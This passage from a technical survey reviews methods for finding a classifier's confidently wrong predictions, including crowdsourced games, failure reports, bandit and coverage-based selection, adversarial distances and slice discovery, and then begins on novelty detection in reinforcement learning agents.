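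The third version split the game into two tasks. In one, players looked only for offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it flagged. Easy errors could no longer crowd out the serious ones, now that they belonged to a separate task. The split also made one form of cheating harder. Previously, a player could call a correctly flagged page harmless and hope that a judge would agree. In the task for missed hate speech, the system could now reject such a page immediately.

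The fourth version made the bonus grow with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. The flat bonus had paid the same for slight and severe errors, so players had no reason to look for the severe ones. Now an error at close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one at 75% earned proportionally less. Players also got a small bonus when the classifier was right but unsure, for example when it gave a hateful page a 60% chance of being hateful.

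### What the players found

The researchers compared the game with stratified random sampling, the standard way of checking such a classifier. They divided the range of confidence scores into equal intervals and drew the same number of pages from each. This method finds more errors than plain random sampling because it includes many pages that the classifier labels with low confidence.

For hate speech, the classifier misclassified 9% of the sampled pages and 27% of the players' submissions. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. Players chose pages they expected the classifier to get wrong, so the 27% is not its error rate.

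Players saw the classifier's answer before they submitted a page, yet 73% of the hate speech submissions failed, meaning that the judges agreed with the classifier. Some players may have wanted only the base payment or the small bonus for uncertain cases, while others may have honestly disagreed with the judges. The paper does not separate these reasons, so it is unclear how many of the failures were due to poor searching.

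The players' errors were also more severe than those in the stratified sample, most of which were near misses. In a quarter of the players' errors, the classifier had classified an objectionable page as harmless with 100% confidence. If that share held for hate speech alone, about one hate speech submission in fifteen was an error of this kind.

At a yield of 27%, finding one error takes about 3.7 submissions. Players would earn at most 51 cents for these, and an intern working at Ipeirotis's rate could judge them for another 28 cents. The total is far below $96, but the two prices are not strictly comparable because the 27% may include harmless pages that the classifier flagged.

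Attenberg and colleagues then tested whether the errors the players found were isolated or formed coherent groups. They trained a new classifier on these errors to separate the objectionable pages from the harmless ones. If the errors had nothing in common, learning from some of them would not help with the rest. In cross-validation, the new classifier did well, and better than one trained the same way on pages from the stratified sample. Each classifier did poorly on the other's pages, which suggests that the players had found kinds of pages that the standard check had not covered.

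The test is good evidence that the errors were not random, but weaker evidence of how large the blind spots were. Ipeirotis noted that once players found a blind spot, such as multilingual pornography, they kept probing it. If a player submits ten similar pages, cross-validation is likely to put some in the training data and others in the test data. The new classifier would then score well even if the blind spot were narrow.

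### Paying for new errors instead of repeats

A bonus based on confidence still lets a player collect repeatedly for the same discovery. Ipeirotis therefore described three levels of reward. The highest is for a confident error that the team could not have predicted, the next is for a confident error that it could have predicted, and the lowest is for a case the classifier was already uncertain about. A team can estimate which errors are predictable by training a model on earlier finds, as in the coherence test.

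The scheme had changed by the time of the 2015 journal version. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) reports that the researchers used trial and error to develop a scoring rule that favoured confident mistakes from diverse web addresses. Citing the journal version, Provost (2017), in *So You've Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?*, gives the rewards as $1 for beating the machine and $0.001 for a case that the machine "already knows". At those rates, players would earn almost nothing by submitting known cases in bulk.

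Neither novelty nor confidence measures how much an error matters. Ipeirotis planned to estimate how common each new kind of error was by searching the web for similar pages, and to pay more for the common ones. A safety team would also want to pay more for errors that could cause more harm. Here is a possible bonus scheme for the traffic-sign system specified earlier, with invented amounts.

| Photograph submitted | Bonus |
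|---|---|
| Accepted outlier that meets the harm criterion, new kind | $5 |
| Accepted outlier that meets the harm criterion, known kind | $1 |
| Accepted outlier with a harmless reading | 10 cents |
| Flagged outlier, or any photograph that shows a listed sign | None |

A player would earn $5 for the first bakery sign that the classifier labels as a 100 km/h limit, and a similar shop sign would then earn $1. But giving players immediate feedback would use up the specification's limit of 10,000 images, since 100 players could try 100 photographs each.

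### CATS4ML and the search for images

Web pages are easy to find with a search engine, but images may be harder. Han, Dong and Demartini argue in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021) that it is unrealistic to ask online workers to create images that a classifier gets wrong, and that even searching the web for such images is too difficult at scale.

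Google's CATS4ML challenge (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) avoided part of this difficulty by giving people a large collection to search. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes how participants searched Open Images, a public collection of labelled photographs, for unaltered pictures that people could interpret reliably but models got wrong. The organisers chose 24 target labels, and each entry paired an image with one of them. An entry scored if human raters disagreed with the average score from several models for that label. The same photograph could therefore score twice, once for a label the models wrongly applied and once for a label they missed.

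The challenge drew 13,000 submissions. In *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, the organisers used them to describe a set of failure modes. People will evidently search for difficult images in large numbers when given a collection and a competition, though the number of submissions is not the number of errors found.

Averaging over several models directs the search towards blind spots that the models share. If one of five models gives a wrong label a score of 0.95 and the other four give it 0.05, the average is 0.23, so the entry would probably not score, even though one model is badly wrong. Averaging makes sense for a public test set, but a team checking one detector should score submissions against that detector alone. The fixed collection also limits what people can find, because no participant can submit a photograph of an object that doesn't appear in Open Images.

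Han and colleagues rely on people's written descriptions of existing images. In their example, a classifier trained only on zebras, birds and trains labels an aeroplane a bird with a confidence of 0.999. The aeroplane is also an outlier under OpenOOD's rule. For each image, their method compares the images with the most similar descriptions to those with the most similar network features. If the two sets differ and the classifier is confident, the image is a likely error. They used existing captions, five for each image, so nobody had to invent or find an example. This makes the work easier but gives up the main advantage of Beat the Machine, that players can bring in examples the collection lacks.

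### Showing people how the classifier decides

Players of Beat the Machine see the classifier's answers but have to guess the reasons for them. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) gives workers a simple rule that approximates the classifier as a hint.

The method first picks a critical class, meaning one where a false positive is harmful. It then learns a set of short rules that describe which inputs the classifier confidently puts in this class. For film reviews with "positive" as the critical class, a rule might cover texts that contain "best" but not "bad".

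A worker sees the rule together with a text that it covers and that the classifier confidently calls positive. The worker then has three options:

- If the review is actually negative, the worker reports it, and the system has found a confident error.
- If the review is positive, the worker edits it until it is negative but still fits the rule.
- If neither is possible, the worker rejects the task.

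For example, a worker could write, "The best part was leaving early." The sentence contains "best" and not "bad", but the opinion is negative. If the rule describes the classifier accurately, the classifier will confidently label the sentence positive.

An algorithm chooses the next rule based on how often each rule has led to errors so far, and occasionally tries less promising rules in case they turn out better. The method scores one point for each error found and subtracts the cost of the worker's action.

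Vandenhof and Law tested this on 10,000 film reviews, 500,000 food reviews and 5,000 text messages, using a simple classifier that looked only at which words appeared. They grouped similar training texts and left one group out to ensure there were errors to find. They compared the method with Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm, which only chooses existing cases for people to label. Contradict the Machine's total score was 67.5% higher on film reviews, 32.1% higher on food reviews and 68.5% higher on text messages. Existing texts and texts edited by workers each accounted for a substantial share of the errors it found.

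Choosing rules at random worked about as well as using the selection algorithm, so the algorithm added little to the improvement. Hiding the rules made the results much worse on the food reviews and text messages, but not on the film reviews, where the rules had a precision of only 60.7%. A rule with such low precision often mispredicts the classifier's output, so a worker can follow it perfectly and still not produce an error.

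This approach could be adapted to novelty detectors by describing what a detector accepts. Given a rule that the traffic-sign detector accepts most images with a red circle on a white background, people could look for beach balls, shop logos and road markings that fit. Such rules are difficult to write for images because people usually don't understand the features of an image network, whereas the words in a review are ready-made features that they do understand. Another limitation is that an edited text proves only that an error is possible, since real reviewers might never write that sentence.

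### Asking people why a model fails

After a search finds errors, someone has to work out what they have in common. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) asked people to help by writing failure reports, which are short descriptions of how or why a model went wrong. In their experiments, workers explained errors that the researchers had already found, but users of a deployed system could also report new ones.

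The main test used a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses, with an overall accuracy above 99%. Each worker on Mechanical Turk received $1 to explain three errors, which took about five minutes. The researchers paid roughly $55 for 163 reports on this classifier. They also collected 55 reports on a system that captions photographs. Those reports often mentioned frisbees because the system described many standing dogs as holding one.

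A program called Deblinder extracts common phrases from the reports and places similar ones near each other on a map. Ten people with at least three years of machine learning experience used it to look for patterns in the glasses errors. Seven suggested that the classifier failed on thin, clear or rimless frames, five suggested dark or tinted lenses, and four suggested covered eyes.

Cabrera and colleagues stress that a common complaint does not prove a blind spot. The reports cover only failures, so the classifier might get most people with clear frames right. The explanation might also be wrong, for example if the people with clear frames all wore them low on the nose. Deblinder therefore lets a developer search for more photographs of the same kind and count the errors, or edit a photograph and see whether the answer changes. For example, if the classifier detects the glasses after a team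 darkens the clear frames in a misclassified photograph, the explanation becomes more plausible.

Cabrera and colleagues also retrained the classifier with 673 extra images, most of which showed the suspected blind spots. At almost every training set size, it did better than a classifier given 644 other images of people with and without glasses, though the advantage shrank as the original training set grew. Ipeirotis and his collaborators had less success with Beat the Machine, where adding the discovered errors to the existing classifier made it worse. Cabrera's team may have done better because they collected new examples of each suspected pattern instead of using only the failures, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

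Failure reports also require inputs that people can understand. Participants in the study thought the reports would suit photographs and captions, but generally not financial data or raw signals. Specialists, such as radiologists looking at X-rays, could help in some cases.

In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) ask people two questions about a classifier that recognises rooms. In the "should-know" task, workers see a photograph with a list of objects and relationships that software has detected. They correct the list, add missing items, rate each item's relevance and choose the smallest set that identifies the room. In the "really-knows" task, they see a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the classifier and name the objects in those areas.

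Comparing the answers gives a readable explanation. If people say that an oven identifies a kitchen but the classifier relied on the ceiling and a chair, the classifier may be ignoring ovens. The method groups similar images so that people are asked about only one from each group, which limits the work. It then treats other images in the group as likely errors if the classifier is highly confident about them.

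The researchers built the errors into the training data. They left beds out of the training images for every kind of room except bedrooms, so that the classifier would associate any bed with a bedroom. They also left ovens out of the kitchen images. Workers on Prolific, another online platform, received $1.15 each, about $10.25 an hour, and examined 300 images from each of two collections.

With 300 images annotated, the method found over 60% of the confident errors with the identified characteristics in one collection and 42% in the other. Across eight tests, its F1 score was on average 31% higher than that of Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm, though the gain ranged from under 5% in two tests to 64% in another. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that are reported. Two of the paper's figures show that the older algorithm found more of the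 errors in one test and that an outlier detector made fewer false reports in another, which contradicts the paper's claim that its method was best on every measure.

Human answers accounted for only part of the gain. Compared with a version that used no human answers, the full method improved precision (the share of reported errors that are real) by 26% and recall (the share of real errors reported) by 10%. Adding the should-know task to the really-knows task improved each by about 5%.

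Sharifi Noorian and colleagues also found some errors they had not planted, such as hospital rooms the classifier labelled as bathrooms because they contained a sink and a counter. But most of the evidence concerns blind spots they had created by removing a nameable object. It is unclear how well the method would work for blind spots that depend on lighting or texture, which people might not think to name.

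### Language models in place of human searchers

People's explanations can also suggest where to look next. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) compared people with a large language model at this task. The classifiers tested were two smaller language models, BERT and Llama 2 7B, which judged the sentiment of film reviews, whether two sentences meant the same thing, and whether a sentence answered a question.

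The process starts with a confident error. In one example, a text says that the writer is sad, and replacing "sad" with "dejected" makes the classifier call it positive with 94% confidence. A person or a language model explains the error, perhaps by suggesting that the classifier handles less common words badly, and then proposes a different weakness that nobody has observed. They write new examples for both ideas, and the researchers use these to retrain the classifier.

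Examples from GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced the number of confident errors by 22.4% on average, compared with 15.8% for examples from people, and cost less than a tenth as much. People did better on some tasks, especially familiar ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so a current model would probably have a larger advantage over people.

The experiment measures how much the examples help in retraining, not how many new blind spots each side discovers. A drop in errors is only indirect evidence that the proposed weakness was real. Even so, a search for misses needs this step from a known error to an untested idea. A language model could suggest a thousand objects that a car's camera might mistake for a speed limit sign. People would then have to find and photograph the most plausible ones, whereas Lippmann and colleagues used text, so the model could write the test cases itself.

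### Cheats, strict judges and shared assumptions

Payment attracts people who want the money without doing the work. Independent judges protected Beat the Machine from players who lied about a page, but judges can be careless too, and a simple error rate is a poor way to catch them. Ipeirotis gives the example of a collection in which 85% of websites are suitable for everyone and 15% are pornographic. A rater who calls every site suitable has an error rate of 15%, which is lower than the 20% of an honest rater who misjudges one in five sites of each kind.

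Honest raters can also look like cheats. In Ipeirotis's slides, AdSafe's own chief executive has an apparent error rate of 73%, because he used stricter standards than everyone else and rated most ordinary sites as needing parental guidance. Whenever he chose "parental guidance", the site was suitable for everyone by the usual standard, so a program could translate his answers. It could not do this for someone who always gives the same answer, because those ratings contain no information about the sites.

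Ipeirotis recommends a method that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979. It starts from the majority's label for each item, estimates what kinds of mistakes each rater makes, gives better raters more weight, and repeats until the labels stop changing. This distinguishes raters who consistently apply a different standard from raters who answer at random, but it cannot determine which standard is right.

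That decision matters because the judges determine what counts as an error. Attenberg and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that nobody would dispute the true label if they knew it. That is often untrue of hate speech. Players who define hate speech differently from the judges lose bonuses for honest submissions. If the judges are stricter than the designers, what looks like a large blind spot may be a disagreement about the definition.

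Competitions can make this worse by rewarding borderline cases. Aroyo and Paritosh criticise ordinary test sets for leaving out the natural ambiguity of real images, but they also want examples people can interpret reliably. When raters split three to two on an image, a model can still disagree with the majority. Requiring a clear majority of raters and a confident wrong answer from the model would remove many such cases, and reporting the disputed ones separately would preserve them.

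Searchers may also share the designers' assumptions. A player who reads only English is unlikely to find the multilingual pornography that Beat the Machine's players discovered. CATS4ML invited researchers and developers from around the world, who differ in language and culture but may have similar ideas about where image models fail. Cabrera and colleagues see this as a reason to collect reports from ordinary users, who may notice problems that developers never considered.

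Some searches need specialised knowledge that ordinary users lack. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described a system for detecting misconduct in financial institutions, for which teams of independent analysts invented cases that nobody had caught before. A team with a traffic-sign detector could similarly recruit lorry drivers, road workers and people from several countries, without at first showing them its own list of suspected weaknesses. If the recruits submit only weaknesses already on the list, the team has learned little about what it overlooked.

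## Choosing which unlabelled cases to check

A team that runs a classifier usually has plenty of unlabelled inputs, such as the images a car's camera recorded last month. The classifier is probably confident but wrong on some of them, but checking them all would cost too much. An algorithm can choose which ones people should check, whereas the players of Beat the Machine had to guess where the classifier would fail.

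The task involves a pool, an oracle and a budget. The pool is the set of inputs on which the classifier is confident. The oracle is a person or process that supplies an input's true label, at a cost. The budget is the number of labels the team can afford. Lakkaraju and colleagues, who published the first algorithm for this task, also pick a critical class, for which a false positive has serious consequences. Their pool contains every input that the classifier assigns to this class with a confidence above 0.65. Their algorithm doesn't need access to the classifier's internal workings or its training data.

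If the novelty score is one minus the confidence and the threshold is 0.35, the detector accepts every input in this pool. A team with a different detector could use the inputs that detector accepted as the pool and ask the oracle which are outliers.

### Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit

The algorithm tries to collect as much utility as possible within the budget. Checking an input x earns

u(x) = 1 if x is a confident error, otherwise 0, minus γ × cost(x).

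Lakkaraju and colleagues set γ to 0.2. Every image costs 1 to label, so finding an error is worth 0.8 and checking a correct prediction is worth −0.2. For texts, the cost rises with length, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest.

The method assumes that confident errors cluster, as the white dogs did in the paper's example of a classifier that relied on colour. It also assumes that the available features can distinguish these clusters. If they can't, finding one error doesn't help to find the next, and no algorithm will do better than checking at random.

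The first step divides the pool into groups. A standard data-mining program proposes many short patterns, each a list of conditions on the features, such as the presence of a certain word or image patch. Each pattern gets a penalty, which is lower if the inputs that fit it have similar features and confidence, if they differ from the inputs that fit other patterns, and if its description is short. The algorithm repeatedly picks the pattern that covers the most remaining inputs relative to its penalty, until it has covered the whole pool. An input that fits several chosen patterns goes to the group whose centre is closest.

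The second step decides which group to draw from next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Drawing only from the best group so far could overlook a better one, while trying all groups equally wastes labels. The algorithm first draws one random input from each group. After that, it always draws from the group with the highest value of

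average utility so far + √(2 ln(n₁ + … + n_K) / nᵢ),

where K is the number of groups and nᵢ is roughly the number of inputs already checked in group i. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for groups with few checks.

Checked inputs leave the pool, so a group that was rich in errors can run out of them. The algorithm therefore gives older results less weight. The weight of a result is the number of inputs left in the group now, divided by the number left just after that result. Both the average utility and nᵢ use these weights. (The paper's text describes the ratio upside down, which would give older results more weight, but its printed equation has the ratio this way round.)

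### Five steps with three groups

Suppose a classifier has confidently labelled 60 images as cats, and the first step has divided them into group A with 10 images, B with 20 and C with 30. The first image from A turns out to be a dog, which scores 0.8. The first images from B and C are cats, which score −0.2 each. All three groups have n = 1, so each gets a bonus of √(2 ln 3) = 1.48.

Group A has the highest total, so the fourth image comes from A, and it is another dog. A now has eight images left, and it had nine left after the first result, so that result now has a weight of 8/9, and n for group A is 8/9 + 1 = 1.89. The fifth image also comes from A, but it is a cat. With seven images left, the three results have weights of 7/9, 7/8 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.42.

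| Labels so far | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 + 1.48 = 2.28 | −0.20 + 1.48 = 1.28 | −0.20 + 1.48 = 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.80 + 1.20 = 2.00 | −0.20 + 1.65 = 1.45 | −0.20 + 1.65 = 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.42 + 1.08 = 1.50 | −0.20 + 1.75 = 1.55 | −0.20 + 1.75 = 1.55 |

The sixth image will therefore come from B or C, even though A has produced the only errors. The bonuses of B and C grew while the algorithm was picking images from A, so one image from A without an error was enough to bring A's score below theirs.

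### The bandit against distance from the training data

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. Two contained 10,000 sentences each, mostly about films, and the researchers removed some subgroups from the training half. In the third, the classifier learned from reviews of electronics and judged reviews of books. The fourth had 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and its training half contained only black dogs and cats of other colours. The budget was 20% of the pool, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 runs.

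As intended, the grouping concentrated the errors, with an entropy 32–37% lower than in random groups of the same sizes. The researchers then measured each algorithm's regret, which is the utility it lost compared with always drawing from the best group. Given the same groups, their bandit had the lowest regret on three datasets and came a close second to an older bandit algorithm on the book reviews. On the photographs, it often drew from a group of white chihuahuas until none were left. It drew less often from a group of white cats, which the classifier mostly got right.

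They also compared the whole method with four simpler ways of choosing inputs to check: at random, by lowest confidence, by greatest average distance to all training examples, and by greatest distance to the nearest training example. All four did worse than the bandit, even though the two distance rankings used training data that the bandit never saw.

Distance to the nearest training example is itself a novelty score, the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. Checking the most distant inputs first evidently did not find the confident errors quickly, so those errors were not the most distant inputs, and a detector using this score would probably accept many of them. A white dog, for example, can be close to the white cats in the training data.

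The comparison does not show that every distance score performs poorly. Lakkaraju and colleagues described each image by which patches it contained, whereas modern detectors measure distance between a network's features. The bandit could also learn from each label, while the distance rankings were fixed in advance. A fairer test would use a search that starts from the distances and then adapts to the labels.

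### Whether a repeated error is worth as much as a new one

The bandit gets the same reward for its tenth white chihuahua as for its first. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this reward does not depend on whether an error is new, whether the errors show how far a blind spot extends, or whether similar inputs are common. On their version of the cats-and-dogs data, most of the first five errors found by an ideal bandit, one that draws from the group richest in errors, were tabby cats near a cage.

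They propose rewarding a set of errors for how well it covers the pool:

U = sum over all inputs x in the pool of confidence(x) × similarity of x to the nearest error found.

The similarity is 1 for an identical input and falls towards 0 with distance. Suppose the pool has two clusters of 100 images each, all with a confidence of 0.8. The search has found one error, in the first cluster. Images in that cluster have a similarity of 0.9 to the error, and images in the second have a similarity of 0.1. A second error in the first cluster that raises the similarity there to 0.95 adds 100 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 4. An error in the second cluster that raises the similarity there to 0.9 adds 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64. Under the fixed reward, the two errors would be worth the same.

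Errors can't be identified until the inputs are labelled, so the search multiplies each possible gain by an estimated probability of error. This estimate starts from the classifier's confidence and changes as labels arrive from the same cluster. If the probability is 50% in the first cluster and 10% in the second, the expected gains are 2 and 6.4, so the search tries the second cluster.

On the same four tasks, this search achieved 24% to 46% more coverage utility than the bandit. On average, it achieved 61% of the coverage utility of a similar search that was given all the errors in advance. The advantage over the bandit is not surprising because, as Bansal and Weld acknowledge, the bandit was designed for a different reward.

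Bansal and Weld also report that their search beat the simple strategy of checking the least confident inputs first. Maurer and Bennette found the opposite in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*. They ran both strategies on 1,000 random samples from each of Bansal and Weld's four datasets, with 100 labels per run, and the simple strategy achieved more coverage utility on every dataset. They attribute this to the utility formula, which counts the confidence of the inputs near an error but not that of the error itself. A search can therefore score well by collecting many errors just above the 0.65 threshold, where they are easiest to find.

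### Errors that a calibrated classifier should make

Maurer and Bennette raise a more basic objection, which also applies to the bandit. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When it is 90% confident, it should be wrong 10% of the time, so finding ten errors in 100 such predictions reveals nothing new. Only errors beyond the expected number show that the classifier is overconfident.

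The standardised discovery ratio is the number of errors found divided by the number expected. The expected number is the sum of one minus the confidence over all the inputs checked.

| Confidence of each input | Errors expected | Errors found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 10 | 4 |

The first search scored higher on the bandit's reward because it found more errors. But it only confirmed what the confidence values already indicated, while the second search found a real weakness.

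A calibrated classifier can still have blind spots. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images as cats with 90% confidence, and 900 of them are white cats and 100 are white dogs. It is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on this pool, yet it is wrong about every white dog. A random check of 50 images would find about five errors, a ratio of 1. A search that learned to pick white dogs would find 50 errors, a ratio of 10. Calibration is an average over many inputs, and the search is meant to find a group for which that average is misleading.

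The objection is also weaker where errors are dangerous, because a team that has planned for one error in ten may still want to know which errors could cause a crash. The objection has no direct equivalent for distance-based detectors. Setting a threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs does not determine what share of the accepted inputs should be outliers, so there is no expected number of misses to subtract.

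The utility in Maurer and Bennette's own search is based on the problem of deciding where to build warehouses. The utility is the sum of a reward of ln(1/(1 − confidence)) for each error, minus the average distance from the inputs in the pool to the nearest error found. An error at 65% confidence adds 1.05, and one at 99% adds 4.61. On the cats and dogs, the median discovery ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On the two sets of film sentences, where the classifier was most overconfident just above the threshold, all the searches had similar ratios.

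This reward only partly meets the objection, because it still rewards finding errors that the classifier already expects. If the classifier is calibrated, checking an input classified with 65% confidence has an expected reward of 0.35 × 1.05 = 0.37, compared with 0.01 × 4.61 = 0.05 at 99% confidence. Without the distance term, the utility would again favour inputs near the threshold.

### Checking the predictions that are easiest to overturn

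*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) uses adversarial attacks to choose which unaltered images to check. If a tiny change to an image reverses a confident prediction, the confidence may depend on an easily disrupted feature.

Their attack needs only the classifier's labels. It starts with a heavily altered image that already gets a different label, then gradually moves it back towards the original while keeping the different label. The researchers record the average change per pixel that remains. Less confident predictions are usually easier to overturn, so the researchers fit a curve that gives the typical change at each confidence level. The adversarial distance is the actual change minus the typical one. For example, if overturning a prediction at 90% confidence typically takes an average change of 2 colour levels, an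 image that takes only 0.5 has an adversarial distance of −1.5. The oracle checks the images with the lowest adversarial distances first.

They tested this on cats and dogs, on greyscale face images with a classifier trained on colour ones, and on footwear with a classifier deliberately trained for too long. They first adjusted each classifier's confidence to match its accuracy on validation data, so that errors would not simply reflect poor calibration. Each of 1,000 runs had a pool of 2,000 images and 50 labels.

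On the cats and dogs, the search had found about four times the expected number of errors after 20 labels, while the bandit, the coverage search and random checking all stayed close to the expected number. The classifier was well calibrated overall, as in the white-dog example above. The first errors were mostly dogs with light fur or on a light background, which reflects the lack of black cats in the training data. After 50 labels, the ratio had fallen to a little over two, probably because the search had already checked the most fragile predictions.

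Checking the least confident images found more errors in total than this search did. So did the coverage search, which also tended to pick images with lower confidence. The better choice therefore depends on whether the team wants many errors or surprising ones.

Bennette and colleagues also found that all the methods spread their checks about equally widely over the pool, and concluded that searches probably do not get stuck in one rich group. But they measured spread over every image checked, not only the errors. A search could check many kinds of image and still find errors of only one kind, so this result does not answer Bansal and Weld's complaint about near-identical cats.

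Adversarial distance needs fewer labels but many more classifier queries, because the attack has to run on every image in the pool. A limit like the 10,000 images in the traffic-sign specification would probably rule it out.

### Retraining between rounds

The searches described so far leave the classifier unchanged. Han and colleagues retrain it after every round, using their comparison between people's captions and the network's features to choose images. They started with a classifier that knew only zebras, birds and trains, then tested it on images that also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. In each round, they chose the 100 images whose captions and features disagreed most about which other images were similar. They added these to the training data with labels derived from the captions, retrained the classifier, and tested it on about 1,000 images.

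Accuracy rose from 46% to 82% by the tenth round and then levelled off. When the researchers added only images from the three missing classes, accuracy reached 83% by the fifth round, but a team can do this only if it knows which classes are missing.

The retrained classifier also became less confident in its remaining errors. At first, its average confidence was 0.79 when it mislabelled examples from the missing classes and 0.68 when it mislabelled examples from classes it had been trained on. After two or three rounds, its confidence in errors on the missing classes had fallen significantly. This turned some unknown unknowns into known unknowns, which a detector based on confidence could flag.

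Han and colleagues report that their method found more errors than the bandit or the coverage search for the same number of selected images. This comparison leaves out the five captions that people must write for every image in the test set before their method can select any. The other two methods need labels only for the images they select. The coverage search also produced a better classifier until each method had selected about 500 images, because its choices were more evenly spread over the missing classes.

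An earlier method does not use captions. Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020), in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, sort images into clusters with a network trained on other data and check those whose cluster does not match the classifier's label. They then train a second network on the results, check the images that it and the original classifier label differently, and repeat. This could miss images that the second network and the classifier mislabel in the same way.

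### Slice discovery starts with labelled data

Slice discovery is a related task that starts with a labelled dataset, so the team already knows which predictions are wrong. The algorithm looks for a slice, a group of similar inputs on which the classifier does badly, and a person then tries to describe what those inputs have in common. This helps to explain errors but does not reduce the amount of labelling needed.

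*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) converts each input into a list of numbers using a model that also converts text, so an image of a snowy road gets a list similar to the one for the words "snowy road". It groups inputs that have similar lists, true labels and predictions, then looks for a phrase whose list is close to those in each group. The researchers tested it in 1,235 settings with known weak slices, most of which they created by making a subgroup rare, linking it to a misleading clue or mislabelling part of it. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

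*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) introduced a simpler method, PlaneSpot. According to *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), PlaneSpot reduces the features in the classifier's last layer to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence and groups the results. The PlaneSpot paper also found that blind spots are easier to discover when a classifier has only one, so tests with a single planted blind spot can make a method look better than it is.

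These algorithms are useful only if people draw the right conclusions from their output. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 participants groups of photographs in which a model had failed to detect an object. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of errors. Participants described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on. To check each of the 180 descriptions, the researchers found up to 40 photographs that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them.

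Participants' descriptions were right more often with Domino and PlaneSpot than with random errors. But a description that fitted most of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be right than one that fitted few. A group of errors, like the failure reports that Cabrera and colleagues collected, can leave out similar cases that the model gets right, so a description still needs a test on new images. People also often described the same group differently.

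### What the pool lacks

None of these methods can find a kind of error that is absent from the pool. If an unusual road vehicle appears in one of every 100,000 images, a random pool of 20,000 images has an 82% chance of containing none. Neither a better algorithm nor a larger labelling budget can change that. The problem is worse if the pool comes from one city in summer. The rule for which cases enter the pool can also exclude errors. For example, a pool restricted to one critical class leaves out every confident error in the other classes.

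Retraining on the errors found has the same limit. Lippmann and colleagues tried to overcome it by adding new examples written by people or a language model. They compared this with correcting the labels of known errors and adding those to the training data. Each approach increased the training data by about 2%. The table shows the average reduction in confident errors, calculated from the paper's results for two classifiers and two kinds of attack.

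| Task | Corrected labels | Examples by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Examples by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 6.2% | 27.7% | 43.7% |
| Is a film review positive? | 8.1% | 23.8% | 18.7% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 9.6% | 18.8% | 2.6% |

New examples usually helped more than corrected labels, which supports the idea that explaining an error can help with cases nobody has found. Participants did best on the first task and worst on the third, which several of them had misunderstood. In one of the four tests on the third task, participants' examples increased the number of confident errors by 5.5%.

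Across all three tasks, these results average 23.4% for the language model and 21.7% for people, a much smaller gap than the paper's introduction reports. The language model's clearest advantage was its cost of $46, compared with $1,072 for 168 participants.

The errors in these tests came from texts altered by two attack programs, one that replaced words and one that changed characters. The researchers used the same programs to find the original errors and to test the retrained classifiers. The reductions in errors therefore show that the new examples helped against further attacks of the same kinds, but are weaker evidence that they would help with rare texts that people write naturally.

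## Searching for unflagged states in reinforcement learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Its situation at each step is its state, and the rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy. Each action affects what the agent observes next, so the agent partly determines its own inputs. A novelty detector should raise an alarm when the state, or the way the world responds to an action, is unlike anything in training.

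A search for images can stop once it finds one that fools the detector. A search for dangerous states must also find a sequence of events that leads the agent there, because a state matters only if the agent can reach it. The searcher can choose the layout of the world, another player's moves, or the starting conditions, as Uesato and colleagues did to find an agent's rare failures. The agent's policy determines the rest. For example, a car whose policy keeps it on the motorway won't reach a level crossing, even if it would handle one badly.

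Novelty may also be invisible in each individual observation. Suppose a robot slides on a wet floor that looks ordinary on camera. Each image is familiar, and only the link between action and result is new. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls a change in what the agent observes a sensory anomaly and a change in how the world behaves a semantic anomaly. A detector that scores one image at a time misses a semantic anomaly unless the anomaly also changes the images.

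### A gridworld in which the detector stays silent

A hypothetical robot crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the left end of the middle row to a goal at the right end. It trained on many layouts of grass and dirt. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal minus 1 for each move, so the robot learned to take the shortest route. The new grid also contains lava, which damages the robot without stopping it. The designer never considered lava, so the reward includes no penalty for the damage.

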